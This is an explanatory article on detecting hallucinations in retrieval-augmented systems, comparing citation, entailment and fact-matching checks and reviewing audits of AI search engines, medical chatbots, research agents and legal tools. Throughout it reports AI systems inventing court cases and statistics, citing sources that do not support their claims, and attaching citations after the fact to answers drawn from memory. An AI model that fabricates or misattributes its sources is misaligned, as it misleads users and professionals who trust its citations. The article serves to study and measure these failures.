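# Citation checking, entailment checking and fact matching as hallucination detectors in retrieval-augmented systems

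## The three checks and what each compares

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches documents relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. Companies use it to build chatbots that answer from their own manuals, policies or case files, and AI search engines use it to answer from web pages. The model does not have to rely on what it learned in training, which may be out of date and may not have included those documents.

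Before receiving any questions, a retrieval-augmented system splits its documents into passages and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. When a question arrives, the system computes its embedding, finds the nearest passages, and adds them to the model's prompt with an instruction to answer from them. These passages are the retrieved context, and the model that writes the answer is the generator. For example, the small system in *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) gives the generator the three nearest passages and instructs it to reply "Not enough information" when they lack the answer. Many systems also number the passages and have the generator cite them by number after each sentence.

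Answers from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) still contain statements that the retrieved sources do not support. RAG researchers call these statements hallucinations, even when they are true. A checker is any program or model that tests whether the sources support the answer.

### Why retrieval does not end hallucination

The software company Vectara runs a public leaderboard that measures how often models' summaries depart from the source text. Each model is told to summarise more than 7,700 articles using only what each article contains. Vectara's detection model, HHEM, then scores every summary between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that in the leaderboard's table of 22 October 2026, HHEM flagged between 6.5 and 19.2 percent of the summaries by the latest models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Newer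 models do not reliably do better, since GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6 percent.

The rate is the share of summaries, not sentences, that HHEM flags as wrong, so it includes HHEM's own mistakes. Refusals to summarise do not count against a model. The test has no retrieval step. The right text is always in the prompt, and the models still add to it or alter it.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems that search and reason in several rounds, gives several reasons why RAG systems can still hallucinate after retrieval. The passages may be on the right topic but lack the fact that answers the question, two of them may conflict, or the model may overlook evidence in the middle of a long prompt. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) notes that even when the prompt contains good evidence, the generator may ignore it, distort it or generalise too far from it.

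Some of this comes from training. A language model's weights store much of its training text, and its output can follow that stored version when a retrieved passage disagrees with it. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) cites 2024 measurements in which even the best models of the time frequently ignored retrieved text that conflicted with what they had learned. *CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) traced the effect to certain deep layers, which overwrite the representation of the passage with memorised content. Fasolino's generator, a small Llama model strictly instructed to use only the context, made the opposite error. Given true but irrelevant passages, it declined all the questions, although it could answer most of them correctly with no passages.

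### Contradiction, addition and falsehood

A made-up example helps distinguish the ways an answer can be wrong. An employee asks a company's assistant about claiming meals on business trips, and the system retrieves two passages.

- Passage 1: The company covers meals abroad up to €60 a day. Staff must file claims within 30 days.
- Passage 2: Since March 2025 the domestic limit has been €40 a day.

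The generator answers in five sentences, four of them with a citation.

- (a) The company covers meals abroad up to €60 a day (cites passage 1).
- (b) The domestic limit is €40 a day (cites passage 1).
- (c) Staff must file claims within 90 days (cites passage 1).
- (d) The company requires receipts (no citation).
- (e) The company set the foreign limit in March 2025 (cites passage 2).

Sentence (c) contradicts passage 1. Sentence (d) contradicts neither passage but adds a claim about receipts, which neither mentions. Sentence (e) is also an addition. It looks well founded because its date appears in passage 2, but that date is for the domestic limit, and neither passage says when the foreign limit began. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) use the term intrinsic hallucination for content inconsistent with the context and extrinsic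 hallucination for content that the context cannot verify. In their dataset, human annotators labelled each sentence Supported, Contradicted, Not Mentioned or Supplementary, and the researchers counted Contradicted and Not Mentioned as unfaithful.

A hallucinated sentence can still be true. The company may well require receipts, as most do, but sentence (d) would still be a hallucination because the generator had no basis for it in the documents. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) applies this rule when scoring checkers, counting a true claim as unsupported if it does not follow from the supplied document. The rule is useful because a company that builds a RAG system usually wants answers that a reader can trace to its documents.

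The reverse case is more troublesome. Suppose the finance department shortened the deadline to 20 days last month and nobody updated the policy page. An answer that gives 30 days still agrees with passage 1 but is now false. No check against the context can find an error in the context, because the check uses the faulty passage as its standard. Chen and colleagues claim that unfaithful content includes factual errors too, but only "assuming accurate context".

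Fasolino's experiment altered passages after retrieval by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting a negation. The model got more questions wrong as the number of altered passages rose, and some of its answers repeated the false name or number. An earlier version of the study estimated how well the passages supported an answer by counting how many of the answer's words also appeared in them. This measure could not detect the alterations because it compared the answer with the altered text, so an answer that copied a false value scored as well supported.

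Systems that search in several rounds can produce the same situation without an attacker. *SoK* describes how such a system may use an intermediate answer as context for the next step. If that answer contains a hallucination, the final answer can match its context but have no basis in any document. A checker can miss this unless it compares the final answer with the original passages.

### Which texts, and who picks the evidence

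Two questions distinguish citation checking, entailment checking and fact matching. Which two texts does the check compare, and who picks the evidence?

Citation checking compares a sentence of the answer with the passage it cites, so the generator chooses the evidence it is checked against. The first step is to look up whether the cited passage exists, which catches invented references and takes very little computation. A human or a model then judges whether the passage supports the sentence. A citation that passes both steps tells a reader where to find support, but it doesn't show that the generator used the passage. The generator can write a statement first and attach a fitting passage afterwards, which researchers call post-rationalisation.

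Entailment checking compares a claim with the retrieved text. A claim is any statement in the answer that a checker can judge supported or unsupported, usually a sentence or part of one. The checker selects its evidence from all of the retrieved text, whether or not the answer cites it. The underlying task is natural language inference (NLI), in which a model receives two texts and labels the pair. The label is entailment if the second text follows from the first, contradiction if the two cannot both be true, and neutral otherwise. Contradiction corresponds to intrinsic hallucination and neutral to extrinsic. The labeller can be a small model trained for NLI, an LLM judge (a general-purpose language model prompted for a verdict), or a decision model (which returns one of a fixed set of answers with a probability and writes no text).

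Whether the checker tests a claim against the passages separately or together affects the result. Small NLI models accept only short inputs, so a program may test the claim against one passage at a time and keep the best score. This method will reject the claim that the foreign limit is €20 higher than the domestic one, because that claim follows only from the two meals passages together.

Fact matching uses an extraction step to pull separate facts from the answer and the sources, then compares the two sets. A fact can be a bare value such as "€60" or "March 2025", a triple of subject, relation and object such as "foreign meal limit, is, €60", or an atomic fact, which is a claim reduced to a single piece of information. If the extraction step misses a fact in the answer, that fact goes unchecked. Missing one in a source passage makes the check wrongly flag a supported statement.

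The three checks overlap because each can involve judging entailment. The support step of citation checking is an entailment judgement that uses the cited passage instead of the whole context. Fact matching can compare bare values as strings, but to decide whether "meals abroad, up to €60" and "foreign meal limit, €60" express the same fact, a program has to judge whether one follows from the other, which is entailment on shorter texts. The same NLI model could make the judgements in all three checks, with a different pair of texts each time.

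### The meals answer under each check

The table shows each check's verdict on the five sentences, assuming the check is applied without error. Fact matching has two columns because matching values alone gives very different results from matching whole facts.

| Sentence | Citation check | Entailment check against both passages | Match of numbers and dates | Match of whole facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
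| (a) Meals abroad, €60 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| (b) Domestic limit, €40 | Flags: passage 1 has no domestic limit | Passes: follows from passage 2 | Passes: €40 is in passage 2 | Passes: same fact in passage 2 |
| (c) Claims within 90 days | Flags: passage 1 gives 30 days | Flags: contradiction | Flags: 90 is in neither passage | Flags: 30 days against 90 |
| (d) Receipts required | No citation to follow; flags only if every sentence must have one | Flags: neutral | Finds nothing to match | Flags: no such fact in either passage |
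| (e) Foreign limit set in March 2025 | Flags: passage 2 dates the domestic limit | Flags: neutral | Passes: the date is in passage 2 | Flags: the date belongs to the domestic limit |

Sentence (b) fails only the citation check. It is not a hallucination by the definition above, because passage 2 supports it, but the generator cited passage 1 instead. The flag is useful to an operator who wants correct citations, since an employee who follows this one will find nothing about domestic trips. An operator who is counting hallucinations should not include it. A study that reports "unsupported citations" therefore measures something different from unsupported claims.

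Sentence (d) has no citation, so a system that uses citation checking needs a policy for uncited sentences. It can accept them, but then any claim the generator leaves uncited goes unchecked. Rejecting them all would also remove uncited sentences that are true and supported.

Matching numbers and dates catches (c), because the wrong figure appears nowhere in the sources. It accepts (e) because it compares values without checking what they refer to, and it can't catch (d), which contains no number. Matching whole facts catches both (d) and (e), but it requires recognising that the foreign limit and the domestic limit are different.

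### Four axes of comparison

Transparency is how far a person can retrace a verdict. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells a checker, call a verdict auditable when someone can trace it to the stored answers and source passages that produced it. That person also needs to see why the checker judged the evidence sufficient. A citation shows where the evidence is, but the judgment that it supports the claim may still be a model's unexplained yes or no. With a comparison of numbers, a person can see both the evidence and the reason for the verdict, since anyone can see that 90 is not 30. An entailment score of 0.31 against twenty passages at once reveals neither, unless the program also records which passage came closest.

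Independence needs splitting, because people use the word for three different properties.

A check is independent of the generator's citations if its verdict stays the same when the generator cites a different passage. By definition, entailment checking and fact matching are independent in this sense, but citation checking is not.

A check can also be independent of the generator's model family. According to do Rosario and Atef, one known fault of LLM judges is a preference for their own generations. A judge from the same family as the generator may therefore be too lenient with it, whichever check it runs. An entailment check run by the generator itself has this weakness even though it ignores the citations, while a citation check avoids it if the support step uses an unrelated NLI model.

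The remaining property is whether two checkers make their mistakes on different claims, which is what matters for combining them. Suppose one checker misses 20 of every 100 unsupported claims and another misses 30. If their errors are statistically independent, 6 of the 100 get past both. If their errors overlap as much as possible, 20 get past both, and the weaker checker catches nothing that the better one missed.

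You cannot tell from overall scores which case holds. Do Rosario and Atef gave the same 495 claims from the LLM-AggreFact benchmark to a decision model and a frontier language model. The two models were statistically tied on accuracy, but they disagreed on 15.2 percent of the claims. The decision model was right on 41 of those claims and the language model on 34.

Granularity is the size of the unit that receives a verdict, which can be a whole answer, a sentence or an atomic fact. If the generator had merged (a) and (c) into one sentence, a sentence-level check would have had to accept or reject the €60 limit and the 90-day deadline together. A fact-level check could have accepted the limit and rejected the deadline. The drawback of smaller units is that a fragment separated from its sentence may lose the words that identify its subject.

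Each check takes compute to run, delays the answer, and needs software that has to be built and maintained. The number of comparisons gives a first estimate of the compute. For an answer of ten sentences with one citation each and a context of twenty passages, citation checking makes 10 comparisons, and entailment checking makes 200 if it tests one passage at a time. Fact matching makes 600 if each sentence is split into three facts and each fact is tested against every passage, not counting the model calls that do the splitting. These counts are only a rough guide, because a checker that reads the whole context at once makes far fewer but longer calls, and comparing two numbers takes almost no compute.

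### Balanced accuracy and false verification

Most claims in a typical answer are supported, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of a checker. If 90 of 100 claims are supported, a program that accepts every claim is 90 percent accurate but catches no hallucinations.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving the two groups equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught)

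The false-verification rate looks only at the dangerous group:

false-verification rate = unsupported claims accepted ÷ all unsupported claims

The miss rate equals one minus the share of unsupported claims caught. The measures diverge in an invented example of three checkers run on the same 100 claims.

| Checker | Supported accepted (of 90) | Unsupported caught (of 10) | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy | False-verification rate |
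|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 90% | 50% | 100% |
| Lenient | 81 | 7 | 88% | 80% | 30% |
| Strict | 63 | 9 | 72% | 80% | 10% |

The lenient and strict checkers have the same balanced accuracy but make different errors. The lenient one lets 3 hallucinations through and wrongly stops 9 good claims, while the strict one lets 1 through and wrongly stops 27. Do Rosario and Atef argue for reporting the false-verification rate beside the headline score, because wrongly rejecting a claim leads to a retry or a second look, while wrongly accepting one sends out a hallucination marked as verified. Hobbs and Hinson stress the opposite error, because every true statement that a checker flags takes up an expert's time, and people learn to ignore a checker that flags too many of them. Both concerns are valid, and which matters more depends on the use, so a hospital and a restaurant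 guide should not set the same threshold.

The false-verification rate is also easy to confuse with the share of approved claims that are wrong. The lenient checker has a false-verification rate of 30 percent, but only 3 of the 84 claims it approved are wrong, which is under 4 percent. That share depends on how many of the 100 claims are hallucinations, so it would rise if there were more of them, even with the same checker.

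Published scores also depend on how they are averaged. LLM-AggreFact combines eleven datasets, and its score is the unweighted mean of the balanced accuracy on each. Do Rosario and Atef's decision model scored 73.3 percent by that method and 79.3 percent when they pooled all the claims. Changing the averaging method alone made a large difference of six points, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which method was used.

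### The practitioners' ranking

Standard Intelligence's undated guide to complying with the EU's AI Act lists the three checks in "increasing order of sophistication and implementation complexity". It describes citation checking as the simplest and most auditable, but warns that it depends on the generator citing accurately. Entailment checking uses a separate NLI model as an independent check, and catches plausible but unsupported paraphrases that citation checking misses. Fact matching is the most granular and takes the most engineering, because the extraction has to be kept working across different subjects. The guide recommends combining citation and entailment checks.

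The guide includes no measurements to support its ranking, so the ranking still needs testing. The meals example already casts some doubt on it, because comparing numbers and dates is a form of fact matching but requires simpler tools than the citation check, which needs a person or a language model to judge support. Entailment checking is always independent of the citations, but it is independent of the generator's model family only if the checker is chosen to be. Fact matching is fine-grained because it splits the answer into small pieces, which a program can do just as well before an entailment check. The case for fact matching therefore depends on whether comparing facts with facts is more accurate than comparing facts with the original text, and whether any gain outweighs the errors that extraction introduces.

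## Audits of citations in AI search engines and legal research tools

A citation check needs only the answer and the sources it cites, so outsiders can run one on a commercial product even if the company keeps the retrieved context private. Researchers have audited AI search engines, medical chatbots and research agents with citation checks, and lawyers now use them on court filings.

### From marker to verdict

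Before anyone can check whether a source supports an answer, a program has to find the citation markers and decide which sentences each one covers. Deciding this is hard because a marker at the end of a paragraph may cover only the last sentence or the whole paragraph. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, counted only the markers inside a sentence. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, wrote a parser that applies a marker to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, had a language model decide from the meaning which citations belong to a sentence.

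An audit's score depends on which sentences a citation marker is taken to cover. Suppose a paragraph has three sentences and one marker at the end, and the cited page supports all three. If the marker covers only the last sentence, the other two count as uncited. If it covers the whole paragraph, all three count as supported. When the page supports only the last sentence, the first two count as uncited under the first rule and as incorrectly cited under the second.

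In a company's own RAG system, the program resolves a citation marker by looking up the passage number in the list the system gave the generator. On the web, it has to fetch the page, which may have moved, gone behind a paywall or changed since the generator used it. Hirsch and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the pages from each system's retrieval log, which also let them discard invented addresses. In one system, they found reports that cited the numbers of internal notes instead of source documents, so a reader could not have followed those markers.

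### Citation recall and citation precision

Auditors usually report two measures, which Liu and colleagues defined as follows:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements that need a citation

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Their scheme requires a citation for every statement about the outside world, even one that seems obvious, but not for questions to the user, such as an offer to explain more.

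The meals answer from the previous section has five sentences and four citations. Only sentence (a), on the €60 limit abroad, has a citation that supports it. Recall is therefore 1/5 (20 percent) and precision is 1/4 (25 percent). An entailment check would also accept sentence (b), even though its citation marker is wrong.

Suppose the generator adds a sixth sentence, "The company covers meals up to €60 a day abroad and €40 at home", and cites both passages. Each passage supports half of it. Liu and colleagues count a partly supporting citation as good if the citations together support the whole sentence and no single citation does. The new sentence is fully supported, which raises recall to 2/6 (33 percent), and both new citations count as good, which raises precision to 3/6 (50 percent).

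A generator can do well on citation recall and badly on citation precision, or the reverse. Adding citations to every retrieved page after each sentence will give high recall but low precision. If the generator cites sources only for its safest sentence, precision will be perfect even if many other claims are left uncited.

### The 2023 audit of search engines

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues sent 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines, Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The queries included past Google searches, Reddit questions, how-to queries, debate topics and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test judged the answers. Three annotators judged each of 250 answers, and pairs of annotators agreed more than 82 percent of the time. A single annotator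 judged each of the remaining answers.

The annotators also rated from 1 to 5 how fluent each answer was and how useful it seemed.

| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Fluency | Perceived utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.40 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.43 | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.51 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.59 | 4.62 |
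| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.48 | 4.50 |

About half of the sentences lacked full support from their citations, and about a quarter of the citations did not support their sentence. YouChat greatly lowered the average recall (the share of sentences with full support), scoring 11 percent while the other three engines averaged 65 percent. It often gave no citations, and the measure counts an uncited sentence as a failure. Its score therefore reflects how little a reader could verify, but does not measure how much of the text was false or departed from the pages that YouChat had retrieved.

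Engines whose answers people rated as more fluent and useful tended to have less precise citations. Across the four engines, citation precision had a correlation of −0.96 with perceived utility and −0.84 with fluency. Four engines are too few to establish a general rule, but Liu and colleagues found a plausible cause. The engines often copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited, and those that copied more had higher precision. When asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution that were supported by their citations but did not answer the question.

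Recall also varied with the type of question, averaging 63 percent on Google queries with a short factual answer and 44 percent on the All Souls essays, which no single web page is likely to answer. An audit that uses only simple factual questions will overstate how well a product does on harder ones.

These products have changed since 2023, so the figures are out of date, but later audits use versions of the same definitions.

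### Replacing the annotators with a model

Human judgements are slow to collect and hard to repeat. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that uses an NLI model to judge whether citations support the statements they are attached to. It has 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, and systems must answer them from fixed collections of 100-word passages.

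To score recall, the program joins all the passages that a sentence cites and uses the NLI model to test whether they entail the sentence. A sentence with no citation scores zero. To score precision, the program tests whether each passage cited by a supported sentence on its own entails the sentence. If a passage does not, the program removes it and tests the remaining passages together. The citation fails if they still entail the sentence. All citations of an unsupported sentence also fail.

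On a dataset of Reddit questions, citation recall was 51 percent for the ChatGPT model of the time and between 44 and 49 percent for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues also had ChatGPT answer without any passages and then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. On questions with short factual answers, this method found 38 percent of the right answers, against 40 percent for the standard method, but its citation recall was only 27 percent, against 74 percent. ChatGPT often wrote correct sentences for which the program could find no matching passage, so low citation recall is poor evidence that an answer is false.

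ALCE also shows that a checker's scores can overstate the improvement when a system uses that checker to choose answers. The researchers generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On the factual questions, the automatic score rose by 8.6 points, from 75.3 to 83.9, while the score from human judges rose by 4.6, from 74.7 to 79.3. The selection improved the citations, but it also favoured answers that the NLI model wrongly accepted. A company that filters answers with a checker should measure the result with a different checker or human judges.

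Gao and colleagues found that a system can get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top retrieved passage as its answer and citing it. Their benchmark, ALCE, therefore also scores fluency and correctness. These scores drop when an answer is too long or leaves out most of what the user asked.

### Medical answers

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used an automated pipeline, SourceCheckup, to test seven models on 800 health questions and judge about 58,000 statement-source pairs. Depending on the model, 50 to 90 percent of responses contained something that the cited sources did not fully support, and some sources contradicted the response.

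GPT-4o with web search still left about 30 percent of statements unsupported, and nearly half of its responses had at least one such statement. The two rates differ because a single unsupported statement is enough to count against a whole response. If each statement had an independent 30 percent chance of being unsupported, only 17 percent of five-statement responses would be fully supported. Slightly more than half of GPT-4o's responses were, which suggests that, unless the responses were very short, the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of them. An audit of only a few responses could therefore easily misjudge the overall rate.

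*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), an article on health misinformation, says that a source should suit the reader's purpose as well as exist and support the claim. Whether it suits that purpose depends on the study's design, its age and the patients it covered. A trial done in adults twenty years ago may fully support a sentence about a drug but still be a poor basis for treating a child, and comparing the sentence with the trial cannot detect that problem.

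### Deep-research agents

A deep-research agent runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. Onweller and colleagues, at the accounting firm PwC, tested 14 models in this role on research questions from two public benchmarks. For each page cited for a claim, they checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the claim's topic and whether it supported the claim's facts. A program did the first check, and an LLM judge did the other two.

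For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of pages were on topic. However, the share of claims that the pages supported ranged from 39 percent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, so checking only that a citation leads to a relevant page would miss many unsupported claims.

The researchers then varied the number of tool calls, such as searches, allowed to two of the models. With at most 2 calls, the cited pages supported 79 percent of GPT-5.4's claims. The figure fell to 46 percent with 10 calls and 17 percent with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80 to 58 percent. Links and relevance hardly changed. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models get facts wrong when they have too much material to combine.

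Their scoring may account for part of the fall. The judge compares a claim with one cited page at a time, so a sentence that correctly combines two pages can fail against both. An agent that reads more pages probably writes more such sentences. The parser's rule about earlier uncited sentences could also penalise an agent that means its citation marker to cover only the last sentence. A drop as large as GPT-5.4's is hard to attribute to scoring alone, but judging the cited pages together would measure it more fairly.

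Hirsch and colleagues studied three open-source systems that ranked highest on a public leaderboard in May 2026: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each system, some agents search and summarise pages, others write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the report. The researchers traced each unsupported sentence back through the agents to the one that introduced the error.

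The researchers sorted the faults into four types. An agent may write something its input does not support, which they call a hallucination. It may also rely on input that had no citation, leave its own sentence uncited, or cite only some of the sources it used. An ordinary recall score counts all four as the same failure.

| System | Citation recall | Hallucinations as a share of errors | Hallucinated sentences, rough estimate |
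|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 31% | 13% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 11% | 8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% | 88% |

The last column is the share of sentences that failed multiplied by the share of errors that were hallucinations, counting each failed sentence as one error. The sample was only 20 research questions, so the estimates are rough, but AI-Q may well hallucinate more than MS-Agent despite having twice its citation recall. Most of MS-Agent's failures were faulty or missing citations on sentences that matched what the agents had read. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, often attached an invented statistic to a source that did not contain it. The system with the highest citation recall may therefore not be the one with the fewest hallucinations.

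Citation faults should also be easier to repair. Hirsch and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt of AI-Q's orchestrator, telling it not to use information without citations. On a larger set of 50 questions, recall rose from 64.5 to 69.6 percent and precision from 87.6 to 91.0 percent. Giving the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of another agent's notes raised recall by a similar amount and precision to 94.1 percent. The gains in recall are not much larger than the standard errors of three to four points, so the true improvement could be smaller.

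### How well automatic judges match people

Most of these results depend on a model's judgement of whether a source supports a claim. Several teams compared such judgements with people's, often reporting Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). Two of the comparisons come from work on scientific writing. *InsightRAG* (2026) presents a system that writes literature surveys, and *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares an LLM judge with 15 researchers who assessed 80 claims.

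| Work | What people judged | Agreement with the automatic judge | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Whether the citations support the sentence | 85% | 0.70 |
| Gao and colleagues | Whether each citation is useful | 78% | 0.53 |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Type of fault, if any, in 50 sentences | 76% | 0.62 |
| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* | Whether a claim has full support | 75% | – |
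| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* | Whether a citation supports its claim | 81% | – |
| *InsightRAG* | Support for 24 claims | 83% | 0.66 |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. Hirsch and colleagues asked for one of six labels, which is harder than answering yes or no, and the two figures from *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* exclude one system whose claims often confused the experts. Human annotators also disagree. Those in the search-engine audit agreed a little over 82 percent of the time, and those of Hirsch and colleagues had a kappa of 0.71 before a third person settled their disputes. The automatic judges come fairly close to these levels of agreement.

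However, their errors tend to overstate support. In 85 percent of the disagreements in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, the model marked the citation as fully supporting the claim and the researcher did not. In *InsightRAG*, the automatic judge was more lenient in all four disagreements. An audit that relies on an LLM judge with this bias may therefore understate a product's failure rate. ALCE's precision score has the opposite bias, because its NLI model has no label for partial support and so rejects some citations that people consider useful.

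Users can expect such a judge to rank systems correctly when the differences between them are large. But it disagrees with people in roughly one case out of five, which is too often to rely on its verdict about a single sentence when an error would have serious consequences. Wu and colleagues had doctors independently assess their pipeline's verdicts and report that these assessments supported the results. The section after next compares the models that can do this job.

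### Invented cases in court

A broken citation usually wastes a few minutes of a reader's time, but a court can punish a lawyer who cites a case that does not exist. In 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited six decisions invented by ChatGPT. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a count by Damien Charlotin of HEC Paris, whose online list of court decisions involving AI-fabricated material had passed 2,000 entries worldwide by November 2026. People without a lawyer accounted for most of them, but licensed lawyers were involved in more than 800. The count includes only fabrications that a court noticed and wrote about, and it gives no error rate because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble.

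Legal publishers sell retrieval-augmented tools that search real case law, which should make invented cases rarer. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, along with GPT-4. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports their result for the leading legal tools as false citations in 17 to 33 percent of responses. Besides invented cases, the Stanford study also counted as hallucinations responses that got the law wrong and "misgrounded" responses, which cited a real authority that did not support the claim.

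A misgrounded citation is harder to catch than an invented one. The case is real and its name and date are correct, so only someone who reads it will see that it doesn't support the claim. Hicks describes a related fault, citing a real case that a later court has overturned. Such a case may support the sentence word for word and still be useless to the lawyer. Detecting this fault requires a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions have treated a case.

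### Looking up whether a source exists

A citation to an American case usually gives the volume, the law report and the first page, as in "347 U.S. 483" for *Brown v. Board of Education*, so a program can use it to look up the case. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit for which Hicks writes, offers a free lookup on its CourtListener site. A user can enter one citation in a web form to find the case. To check a whole brief, a developer can send the text to a programming interface that compares every citation with more than 18 million in the database and flags those it cannot find. The interface does not check whether the cases support the claims they are cited for. Hicks says that still takes "a careful read".

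A citation can also be partly right. An invented case can have the citation of a real one, so the program or the user must compare the names as well. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles the same problem in scientific references. It splits a reference into title, authors, year and identifiers, then searches scholarly databases for the closest real publication. A language model scores the match from 0 to 10, and two thresholds sort the references into exact matches, real papers with wrong details, and inventions. If an identifier leads to a real paper with a different title, a second model reviews the reference.

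The researchers tested the system on 982 physics references, about two thirds of which they had deliberately corrupted. It labelled 88.9 percent of the held-out test references correctly, 5.7 percentage points more than the best language model they prompted with examples. Those errors matter less in a closed RAG system, where the program numbers every passage and can check with certainty whether a cited passage exists.

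Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes an open-source program that extracts the case citations from a filing, verifies that each case exists, and then judges whether the case supports the text. Language models do part of the work, and a framework from IBM makes them retry until their output satisfies rules the developers wrote in ordinary code. Those rules can guarantee a verdict's form but not its correctness. The team ran the tool on 26 public filings known to contain false citations, taking about eight minutes per document. The announcement gives no accuracy figure, and because every test filing was faulty, the test cannot show how often the tool would wrongly flag a clean one.

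### When the database is incomplete

Looking up a citation can show only that it is missing from a particular database. Ovcharov tested how much this matters by checking the same answers against a small and a large version of one database. He collected 400 answers to questions about Ukrainian law, 100 from each of four commercial models, and extracted the articles of law they cited. The database listed articles that Ukrainian court decisions had cited. He scored each answer by the share of its citations that appeared in the database.

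The small version, from May 2026, held about 467,000 citation records, and checking against it classed between 15 and 21 percent of the models' citations as hallucinated. The version built from the same court registry about ten weeks later held 331 million records, and checking the same answers against it reduced the rate to between 0.1 and 1.1 percent. Ovcharov had published the higher rate as a finding in an earlier version of the paper, where it looked credible partly because it was close to the Stanford figures.

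A simple model explains the difference. If a database contains a random share *p* of all citation records, and courts have cited an article *k* times, then

chance that the article appears in the database = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The small database had about one record for every 700 in the large one. At that rate, an article that courts have cited 1,000 times has a 76 percent chance of appearing, and one they have cited 100 times has a 13 percent chance. A correct citation to an obscure article will therefore usually look fabricated. When Ovcharov applied the formula to his data, it reproduced the scores from the small database to within about two percentage points, without using information about the language models.

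A check against an independent register of legislation confirmed that the small database was at fault. The database had flagged 54 different citations by a fifth system, a RAG product that Ovcharov analysed separately, but all 54 articles were real. One answer about customs violations cited the six consecutive articles on that subject, none of which were in the small database.

The large database flagged only four citations by the main models. Two were to articles that don't exist, including article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at article 193. One was to a real article that no court decision in the database had cited. The fourth may have been to a repealed article, but Ovcharov could not confirm this. A flag from the large database is worth investigating, but four flags are too few to rank the models. He found no statistically reliable difference between any two of them with either database.

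Ovcharov expects gaps to be a bigger problem for case law, because case collections are less complete than statute collections, though he has not tested this. A lawyer who gets a flag from CourtListener should therefore search elsewhere before accusing anyone of fabrication. Anyone who publishes a hallucination rate based on lookup should also state the size and date of the database, since the rate means little without them.

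### Cost, uncited sentences and wrong markers

A reader who doubts the verdict of a citation check can open the source and judge whether it supports the claim. How long this takes depends on how much text the citation covers. Gao and colleagues used 100-word passages partly because people can verify them quickly, while commercial search engines often cite whole web pages. Annotators in the 2023 audit needed about four minutes to rate an answer with citations, and the researchers paid them a dollar per answer.

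Looking up a citation takes very little effort, but judging whether the source supports the claim takes a person's time or a model call. The lookup mainly catches invented sources, which are rare in a closed RAG system.

Citation recall counts every uncited sentence as a failure. An operator who adopts that rule should instruct the generator to cite every factual sentence, and exempt greetings and questions to the user.

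A wrong citation marker needs a different fix from a hallucination. After the check flags a sentence, the program can test it against the other retrieved passages. If one supports it, as passage 2 supports sentence (b) of the meals answer, the program can correct the marker without changing the text. If none does, the system should remove or rewrite the sentence. A corrected marker shows the reader where to verify a statement, though the generator may have got the statement from somewhere else.

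## A planting experiment on whether models use the passages they cite

A generator can cite a passage that supports its sentence without having used that passage to write it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also had a causal influence on the statement. Its example is a question about the capital of Germany. One retrieved passage names Berlin as the capital, and another is about Berlin's night-life. If the generator takes the answer from the first passage and cites it, the citation is faithful. But the generator may instead write "Berlin" from knowledge stored in its weights and attach a passage afterwards. If it attaches the first passage, the citation is correct but post-rationalised. If it attaches the second because the word "Berlin" appears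 there, the citation is both post-rationalised and incorrect.

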